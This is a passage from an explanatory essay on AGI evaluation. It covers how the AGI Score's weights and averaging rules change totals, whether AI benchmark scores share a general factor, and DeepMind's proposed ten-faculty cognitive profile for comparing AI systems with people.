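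The boundary between an ability and a workaround is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, so not every addition is a workaround. They allow web search for the point on current affairs but forbid it for the hallucination points. Their examples of contortions don't include writing out intermediate steps before answering, although this also uses skill with language to support reasoning. They ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can use such steps.

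Good text notes could in principle handle at least five of the storage items: user preferences, taught procedures, the gist of a story, past conversations and exact short texts. If a grader allowed notes and they worked perfectly, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 62%. Notes would help much less with recognising a voice after two days, so allowing them wouldn't remove the storage problem.

How a grader should treat the notes depends on what conclusion the score is meant to support. Testing whether the model itself can learn requires removing them, just as a psychologist takes away a notebook before a memory test, but someone deciding whether to rely on the whole product should leave them in place. In that case, the fair way to find a brittle workaround is to make the test long enough for it to break. Reynolds suggests retesting after delays and under changed conditions, which could show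 whether a scaffold extends a system's abilities or only substitutes for a missing one. If a system still remembers correctly after months of real use at an acceptable cost, a zero for memory would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Reporting results with and without the added tools would serve both purposes.

### What 57% means

Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", but their own forecast suggests that the points don't represent equal steps. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, while memory storage would need a breakthrough. The ten points for storage could therefore take longer to gain than many of the others combined, or come all at once if one new method worked.

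Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious about the total than their abstract suggests. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, and note that the sample questions are in English and not culturally neutral. They also warn that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and be seriously impaired by a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the cognitive profile (the separate domain scores) along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that intelligence requires consistently adequate ability across domains, and proposes other ways of averaging the same scores.

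The weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the definition as written, because a system must earn every point to reach 100%, whatever positive weights are used. They do affect scores below 100%, which are the only ones anyone has reported, and they would matter if people adopted a lower threshold. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model scoring 96% could still have failed the hallucination test completely, since that test is worth four points.

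The profile would make such a failure easier to find, but each domain score is also a sum and can hide a failure within the domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval, with four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucination.

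## How weights and averaging rules change the total

GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% is the plain average of ten domain scores, so anyone can recalculate it under other rules. Converted to percentages, those scores run from 0 for memory storage to 100 for mathematics and for reading and writing. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati accepts the scores almost unchanged but objects to the plain average because it lets full marks in mathematics offset a zero in memory storage. Under Fourati's rule, GPT-5's total is 24%.

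### Generalised means

Fourati uses a family of averages called generalised means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here each s is a domain score, n is the number of domains, and p sets the compensability, or how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and when p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score.

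Two invented systems with two domains each show the effect.

| | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Scores of 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |

Improving from 10 to 11 and improving from 90 to 91 raise the uneven system's arithmetic mean equally, but the first raises its geometric mean almost nine times as much as the second.

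The geometric mean still lets strengths offset weaknesses. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, advises against both the arithmetic and the geometric mean when a gain in one dimension can't make up for a loss in another. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that rejects any AI-drafted memo with a citation nobody can trace, however good the rest is. The firm needs a minimum standard for citations, which an average doesn't provide.

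Fourati applied several values of p to GPT-4 and GPT-5, then averaged the results over every p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing one.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's total of 58 predates the correction to its working memory score. With the corrected scores, the arithmetic mean is 57, the geometric mean 15 and the average over p about 23. Fourati's stricter measure makes both models look further from AGI but makes recent progress look faster. GPT-5's total is more than three times GPT-4's under that measure, compared with about twice under the arithmetic mean.

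### One zero among ten scores

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. GPT-5's geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaces very low scores with a small floor, described as a minimal detectable competence. The published figures match a floor of one millionth of the full scale, or 0.0001%. Changing only the floor gives these results for the corrected scores:

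| Floor | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 57.0 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| 1% | 57.1 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| 5% | 57.5 | 45 | 27 | 44 |

The battery's scores are too coarse to justify a floor as precise as 0.0001%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, each worth 10% of a domain, so a system with no memory storage would score the same as one with a little. A floor of 5%, or half a point, is at least as defensible. Giving GPT-5 a true zero, on the grounds that it retains nothing between sessions, would make its geometric mean zero too, the same as that of a system that failed everything.

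The floor also makes the total extremely sensitive to a first small success. Suppose GPT-5 earned one point for memory storage by recalling a short text exactly after a delay. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58. With Fourati's floor, its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 49, and its average over p from 23 to 48. Fourati describes a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 with a storage score of 30, and welcomes the large gain in its total because fixing the weakest ability should help the whole system. That may be true if the memory is good enough to learn from experience, but recalling one passage seems too small an improvement to double a measure of general intelligence.

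GPT-5's zero depends on where the domain boundaries lie. If a grader combined storage and retrieval, as Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory does, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 points for memory, or 20%, and would have no zeros. Across the resulting nine domains, its arithmetic mean would be 61, its geometric mean 54 and its harmonic mean 46. The average over p would be 54, more than twice the original figure, and would not need a floor.

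Splitting the domains more finely has the opposite effect. Fourati also calculated geometric means within each domain, where GPT-5 has more zeros. Its reasoning score fell from 70 to 19, mainly because it missed the single point for adapting to changed rules, and its hearing score fell from 60 to about 1. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But if the domains were split finely enough, almost everyone would score zero on something. With Fourati's floor, the blind historian who could reach at most 86% on the AGI Score would have a geometric mean of at most 24%. Using a strict averaging rule therefore requires a separate argument that each domain is indispensable.

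The total also depends on the range of p. Fourati picked −1 to 1 because much stricter rules depend almost entirely on the weakest domain, while more lenient ones can hide a complete failure. This supports using moderate values, but it doesn't determine the endpoints. With the original floor, GPT-5's average is about 45% for p between 0 and 1, and about 1% for p between −1 and 0.

### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

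Fourati also cites results from two other benchmarks as evidence for the lower total. Two configurations of GPT-5 solved about 18% and 10% of ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the coloured-grid puzzles. Both results are closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to its 7% on Fourati's measure.

These matches, such as the one between 18% and 24%, are weak evidence because the percentages are on different scales. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of the test's puzzles that a system solves, and the test's designers decide how hard those puzzles are. If they had included more easy ones, GPT-5's score would have been higher with no change in its intelligence.

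Fourati's own appendix contains a counterexample. It applies the same measure to 17 published benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, and gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a total of 67%, although the model scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. This total is not directly comparable with the one based on the ten domain scores, because the inputs differ, but it shows that any match with ARC-AGI-2 depends on which tests go into the total. A match also depends on which outside benchmark is chosen. GPT-5.1's scores on the 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%, so a critic could find a match for almost any total. Its score of 61.6% on a test of handling long documents is 3.6 points from GPT-5's 58%, a smaller gap than the 6 points between 18% and 24%.

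The appendix also shows how much GPT-5's one zero, in memory storage, lowers its total. The geometric mean of its other nine domains is 58%. Gemini 3 Pro has no score near zero on the 17 benchmarks, and its arithmetic mean is 72%, only five points above its total on Fourati's measure.

A better test would check whether Fourati's measure predicts many models' success on new tasks more accurately than the arithmetic mean does. Comparing only GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't show which measure predicts better, because both rank the two models in the same order.

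### Weights from human data

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds changes the weights and keeps the arithmetic mean. The proposed "centrality" weights combine human data with a judgment:

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

Each domain's g value comes from its loading, which is its correlation with the general factor in people. Its s value comes from Reynolds's judgment of how far other abilities depend on that domain. Reynolds rescales each set of values to sum to 1 and varies λ, the weight on g, from 0.6 to 0.9, so the human data always count for more than the judgment.

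Reynolds illustrates the effect with a hypothetical model that scores 90 for reasoning, 85 for memory storage and 80 for memory retrieval, but only 40 for speed and 35 for hearing. Its total is 68% with equal weights and 71% to 76% with centrality weights, depending on λ, which sets the balance between the two sources. The range would be wider if it also allowed for uncertainty about the loadings or Reynolds's judgments.

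For GPT-5, Reynolds's sample weights give a total of about 64%, seven points more than equal weights do, mainly because they count knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning more heavily, and GPT-5 is strong in these areas. They also reduce the amount that its lack of memory storage takes off the total.

A loading describes how people differ from one another. If people who reason well also tend to do well on other tests, reasoning has a high loading. As Reynolds acknowledges, this doesn't show that reasoning causes the other successes. A low loading also doesn't show that an ability is unimportant. Nearly every adult can remember yesterday's conversation, so a test of that ability would barely distinguish between people and might have a low loading, even though losing the ability would be disabling.

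The pattern may also be different in AI systems, whose abilities depend on their training data and on whether developers added components such as vision. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but no memory storage, and data from people who can store memories can't show how many points a system should lose for that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with an educated adult, but this doesn't by itself justify human weights. The definition requires a system to match the adult's abilities, and doesn't imply that the abilities that best distinguish one adult from another deserve the most points.

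Reynolds treats the human weights as a starting point and suggests experiments to improve them. A developer could limit how much a system retains, or switch off its step-by-step reasoning, and measure how far its other scores fall. The results would be direct evidence of which abilities matter in AI systems. But they might differ between designs, and evaluators would still need common weights to compare systems.

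### Units and spread

Weights are hard to interpret unless scores in different domains share a common unit. Reynolds points out that putting legal and quantitative scores on the same scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 an equal improvement in both. One possible unit is a system's percentile rank among human adults, so that moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts equally in every domain. That would work poorly for abilities such as reading speed, in which AI systems are far beyond the human range. Another is value to a particular user, but a translator and a radiologist would value vision very differently.

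The OECD handbook warns that people usually read weights as measures of importance, although in an arithmetic mean they set how much of one indicator can make up for a shortfall in another. The AGI Score uses equal weights, so a point gained in speed offsets a point lost in reasoning, and anyone who defends equal weights has to defend that trade-off.

The geometric mean avoids part of the problem. Doubling every system's score in one domain raises all the geometric means by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. But adding the same number of points to every system's score in one domain can change the ranking, which it can't do under the arithmetic mean.

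Two domains with equal weights can have very unequal effects on a ranking. In this invented example, each domain counts for half of the total.

| | Knowledge | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 92 | 10 | 51 |
| System D | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| System E | 88 | 50 | 69 |
| System F | 86 | 70 | 78 |

The ranking is the same as the ranking for memory alone and the reverse of the ranking for knowledge. The systems differ by up to 60 points in memory but only 6 in knowledge, so knowledge can't affect the order.

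Psychometricians distinguish the nominal weight, which the evaluator chooses, from the effective weight, which also depends on the data:

effective weight = covariance of (w × domain score) with the total / variance of the total

The effective weights always sum to 1, and here they are 1.11 for memory and −0.11 for knowledge. Because they can be negative, they are awkward to read as shares of influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, prefer to measure the fraction by which the variation in the total would shrink, on average, if one component were held fixed. When the total's relationship to the component is a straight line, this fraction is the squared correlation between them.

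In one paper's example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. The three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications therefore account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variation in the total. The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, but its own formula gives 1/9, or 11%. Giving all three the same variance doesn't necessarily equalise their influence. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications.

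In published rankings, too, a component's influence can differ from its stated weight. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the teacher-student ratio and citations per academic each had a nominal weight of 20%, but citations had about twice as much influence by Paruolo and colleagues' measure. They found that in most of the six indices they studied, no set of positive weights could have given the components their stated importance, because of how the components were correlated.

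The AGI Score gives 30% of its nominal weight to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same scores in all three, so these domains contribute nothing to the 30-point gap between the models. If some later systems gained full marks for storage while others stayed at zero, that domain alone would separate their totals by ten points.

An evaluator can standardise each domain's scores by dividing them by their standard deviation, which gives every domain the same spread. In the example, systems C to F would then all tie, because a 2-point difference in knowledge would count as much as a 20-point difference in memory. That is hard to justify if 2 points could easily be noise. Standardised totals also depend on which systems are compared, so adding a new model can change the order of the old ones.

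### Sensitivity analysis

Since no calculation can identify the right weights, people who build country indices often test how much their choices matter. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating the index many times while varying the list of indicators, the scaling, the weights and the averaging rule, and allowing for errors in the data. Uncertainty analysis gives the range of results, and sensitivity analysis then shows which choices contribute most to it.

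The handbook illustrates the effect of weights with an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, recalculated using five weighting methods. Finland came first every time, once in a tie with the United States and Sweden. Norway ranged from 5th, under a method that gives each country the weights most favourable to it, to 16th, when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs. A reader can therefore rely on Finland's position much more than on Norway's.

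For GPT-5, the totals calculated above range from 0% to 64%. Those based on the arithmetic mean all fall between 57% and 64%, so the weights matter much less than the choice of a stricter average and the treatment of one zero. No set of positive weights and no generalised mean could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in all ten domains. For two models with different strengths, as in the first example of systems A and B, a sensitivity analysis would show how much the weights could change before the order changed.

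Recalculating the total can't show which alternative is right, and the range of results depends on which alternatives the analyst includes. Reynolds's range of 71% to 76% is narrow partly because every calculation uses an arithmetic mean. A stable total can also be invalid. The OECD handbook says that robustness isn't enough to make an index sensible, and that a sound theory of what the index measures is more important. Recalculation also can't recover anything the original tests left out, such as ethical conduct.

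## Whether AI test scores share a general factor

The choice of weights would matter much less if the same systems scored highest in every domain. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explains why. Researchers who have since looked for the same pattern in AI systems usually find it, but they disagree about what produces it.

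### Extracting a factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each system and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from system to system, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the tests. Since K rescaled tests have a total variance of K, dividing the eigenvalue by K gives the share of the variation that the component accounts for. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the result is

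share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance in scores for four tests and about 54% for twelve. It would still explain 25% for four uncorrelated tests, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test or due to error. In the same example, a general factor would account for 50% of the variance no matter how many tests there were.

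*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance in those scores explained by a general factor (g) at 40% to 50%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment.

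### Factors without a general ability

Few psychologists doubt that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but a general ability is only one possible cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered another, now called sampling theory. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, much as real test scores do. An analyst would find a strong general factor in these scores even if no process took part in every test.

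Mutualism is a more recent explanation, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what they read, and reading then adds to their vocabulary. Krakauer therefore separates "psychometric g", a statistical summary of the scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes them. In both sampling theory and mutualism, psychometric g exists without psychological g.

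Language models' test scores can also share a general factor because the models learn from overlapping collections of text and their developers work towards the same well-known benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

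### Correlations among AI tests

Ilić and Gignac did the first large study of this kind on language models. In March 2024 they took the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Two larger samples, filtered less strictly for duplicates, gave similar results.

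Ilić and Gignac did not find the four expected abilities beneath the general factor. Their planned model fitted the data only if two of the abilities had negative variances, which is impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted poorly. They eventually got an acceptable fit with a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined, and three extra links between pairs of tests. They found this structure by exploring the same data they fitted it to, so it still needs checking on new AI models.

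Kearns counts mathematics as a separate ability only if mathematics tests correlate with one another (convergent evidence) and correlate less with tests of other subjects, such as history (discriminant evidence). Ilić and Gignac's data meet this standard poorly. Questions on law, ethics and philosophy correlated 0.98 with questions on health, while two tests built from the same set of elementary mathematics questions correlated only 0.35, the lowest figure in the study. Measurement error can't fully explain the low correlation, because the two mathematics tests were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.80.

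Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results provides slightly better discriminant evidence. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This gap is small. High correlations between domains support combining the scores into a total, but they weaken the case for reporting a cognitive profile, which treats each domain score as a measure of something distinct.

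The choice of tests probably makes the general factor look stronger. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, so they share a source and a multiple-choice format. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. The paper presents this result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

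Studies disagree on how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's finding of a single general factor with a 2023 study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Kearns notes that the 2023 study covered only 29 models and had a poor statistical fit. The blog's explanation is that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. It adds that psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and that AI may need different ones.

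Ilić and Gignac had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or speed, each of which has a domain in the AGI Score. This is partly why they called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence. They also said it might reflect achievement, meaning what a system has learned from training on similar material, rather than an ability to handle new problems. Krakauer reports that they concluded it reflects achievement, but they leave the question open in their article.

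### Progress as a source of correlation

A sample that mixes old and new models can produce a general factor from progress alone. For example, two early models might score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on a pair of tests, and two later ones (80, 90) and (90, 80). Within each generation, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. Pooling all four models gives a correlation of about +0.95 and a first principal component that explains 97% of the variance. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among pupils aged 5 to 16 because both increase with age.

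The pooled factor accurately describes the scores, because the later models are better at both tests. But a developer would be wrong to infer from it that work on one ability will improve the other.

Krakauer checked how much of the general factor in real scores comes from progress. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). For those models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

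Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Unlike the four invented models, then, a real model that is above the trend on one benchmark tends to be above it on the others. Part of the 77% could still reflect progress over time if scores improved in jumps that a straight line doesn't capture. Models released in the same month may also differ greatly in size.

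### The reported decline

Krakauer also claims that the general factor peaked in 2023–24 and then weakened as developers began to specialise. To support this, the paper divides the models into four periods and analyses each separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. The eigenvalues of a correlation table for four tests must add up to 4, so the first component's share limits how large the second eigenvalue can be. Two of the published second eigenvalues exceed that limit.

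| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Most it could be | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.44 | 1.41 |

The likely cause is a scaling error. Standardising scores with one variance formula and computing correlations with another multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Dividing by this factor gives the last column, and the two middle values then match those in Krakauer's appendix. The percentages don't change, because the error scales all the eigenvalues equally.

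Krakauer uses a rule of thumb that counts a second factor if its eigenvalue is above 1. After the correction, the earliest period no longer meets this threshold. The latest period still does, but with only four models that is weak evidence. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance, which is close to the reported 64%. Even with seven models, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty in the shuffled data in Krakauer's appendix. Krakauer accepts that the second factor in the latest period can't be confirmed statistically.

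The comparison on five benchmarks is more reliable because it has seven models in each period. The first component fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. Krakauer argues that this can't be an effect of progress, since the models within each period were released close together. But the earlier period was twice as long as the later one, and MATH scores were rising during it at an average of 34 points a year, so some of the 92% could come from progress. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which left the models less room to differ. When Krakauer instead added models to the sample one at a time, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

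Krakauer also reports trade-offs masked by the general factor. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the component would produce most of this pattern even if the models did not trade one ability for another. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

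MATH and GPQA remained positively correlated, at 0.59, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. These pairings might reflect a distinction between hard reasoning and routine execution. But the MATH–GPQA correlation may depend heavily on which models are in the sample, since it fell from 0.92 in the earlier group of seven models to 0.13 in the later one.

### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size could create a general factor, just as progress could. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

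To test this, Kearns took 4,395 open models and their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and object counting. An ordinary factor model treats the scores as

scores = loadings × factors + error

Kearns modified the ordinary factor model by letting the factors depend on the logarithm of an AI model's size and by making scores follow an S-shaped curve, because a score has less room to change when it is near chance level or full marks. The ordinary factor model produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance explained by the factors. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory.

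The general factor doesn't seem to have split because of the size term. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term, and its three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. All the versions let the factors correlate, so a general dimension could still be present as a correlation among the three.

A simpler calculation in the same thesis gives a clearer result. Kearns predicted each task score from model size alone, subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but what remains is about as large as the average correlation between tests in people. If larger models can do more because they are larger, removing the effect of size also removes some real differences in ability.

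Kearns's prediction experiment supports the same conclusion. It hid one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the hidden scores of the best-performing fifth of models. The average squared error was 3.56 when the prediction used size alone, 1.47 with principal components, and 1.16 with Kearns's factors. The difference between 1.47 and 1.16 is not statistically significant. But principal components predicted scores more accurately than size on all 19 tasks, so a model's scores on other tests contain information that its size doesn't.

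### Fitted capability indices

Some researchers start by assuming a general dimension and use it to put every model on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program finds the values that best reproduce the known scores, which in this case were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if they never took the same test.

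Nobody has to choose weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

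Epoch AI found the same kind of specialisation using principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half the variance in a similar set of scores. A second, of borderline significance, separated models that were good at agentic tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because Claude models ranked highest on it. This is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models of 2024 and 2025 did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use a new benchmark of an unusual ability that no developer had trained for. If models' scores on it still followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep world. Outsiders can't easily build such a benchmark, because they don't know what was in the training data.

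A capability index is more useful if it predicts something outside the benchmarks that went into it. Ho and colleagues compared their index with time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. An AGI score would need this kind of evidence that the combined measure generally predicts better than its parts. But capability and time horizons have both risen steeply over the years, and this shared trend inflates the correlation. Checking the prediction among models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test.

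Indices built separately also agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built an index from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, this index correlated 0.95 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' method. General factors from different human test batteries correlate about as strongly with each other, although the AI figure again comes from models of very different ages.

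### A ranking without a threshold

There is strong evidence for a broad dimension in AI benchmark scores. It remains after controlling for a time trend and model size, and it helps predict results on held-out tests. An evaluator can reasonably use it to say that one model is more capable than another across the kinds of tasks benchmarks cover, especially when the gap between them is large.

None of this determines how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In Ho and colleagues' formula, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).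 *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also describes the zero point and unit of its capability scale as arbitrary.

Even the distances between scores depend on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Epoch index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside unit such as hours of human work, but this also makes it harder to interpret. Tying the index to time horizons gives it a unit, and Ho and colleagues' extrapolation reaches a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Someone would still have to argue that a particular number of weeks amounts to general intelligence.

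Including human work in a benchmark doesn't necessarily provide a threshold either. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, fits an index to current coding agents and sets one of them, Kimi K2.7, at zero. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first and GPT-6 Astra second. The index measures each agent against a human reference solution, but the reference has no score of its own because its code can't outperform itself. Krakauer's general factor scores run from 0 to 100, like the AGI Score, but 100 means only the best of the 19 models, which was OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024.

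Correlations also can't show that every system lacks a particular ability. If every model scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on the AGI Score, that domain has no variance and can't correlate with any other. An analyst would have to drop it, and could still find a strong general factor among the remaining domains. The published AGI Scores can't show whether the ten domains share a factor, because they cover only two models, and with two models the first principal component always accounts for 100% of the variance.

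Ilić and Gignac avoid the problem of a threshold by using "general intelligence" to mean the pattern of positive correlations rather than human-level performance. This pattern can occur at any level of ability, and they cite studies that found it in dogs, orangutans and deer. The highest-scoring dog in one of those studies would have general intelligence in this sense but fall far short of the educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

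## Comparing AI systems with people on cognitive tests

A general factor can rank AI systems against one another, but only a comparison with people can show how close any of them is to human level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's plan for such a comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They object that earlier measures, including the AGI Score, leave out parts of human cognition and lack good data on how people perform. Their plan produces a cognitive profile that shows where a system stands among people on each ability, with no overall score.

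### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten "faculties", eight of them basic and two composite. The composite faculties combine several basic ones.

| Faculty | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Basic | Taking in and processing images, sound and text |
| Generation | Basic | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Basic | Focusing on what matters |
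| Learning | Basic | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Basic | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Basic | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Basic | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, including calibration |
| Executive functions | Basic | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Composite | Finding effective solutions in particular subjects |
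| Social cognition | Composite | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

Unlike the AGI Score, the list has no separate entries for mathematics or speed. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed alongside the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, so their profile, like the AGI Score, doesn't cover conduct.

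The faculties describe what a system accomplishes, not how. Memory, for example, isn't split into long-term and short-term, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often don't disclose the components and outsiders may be unable to separate them. A product that keeps a user's preferences in a text file could then get credit for memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file a workaround. Burnell and colleagues concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

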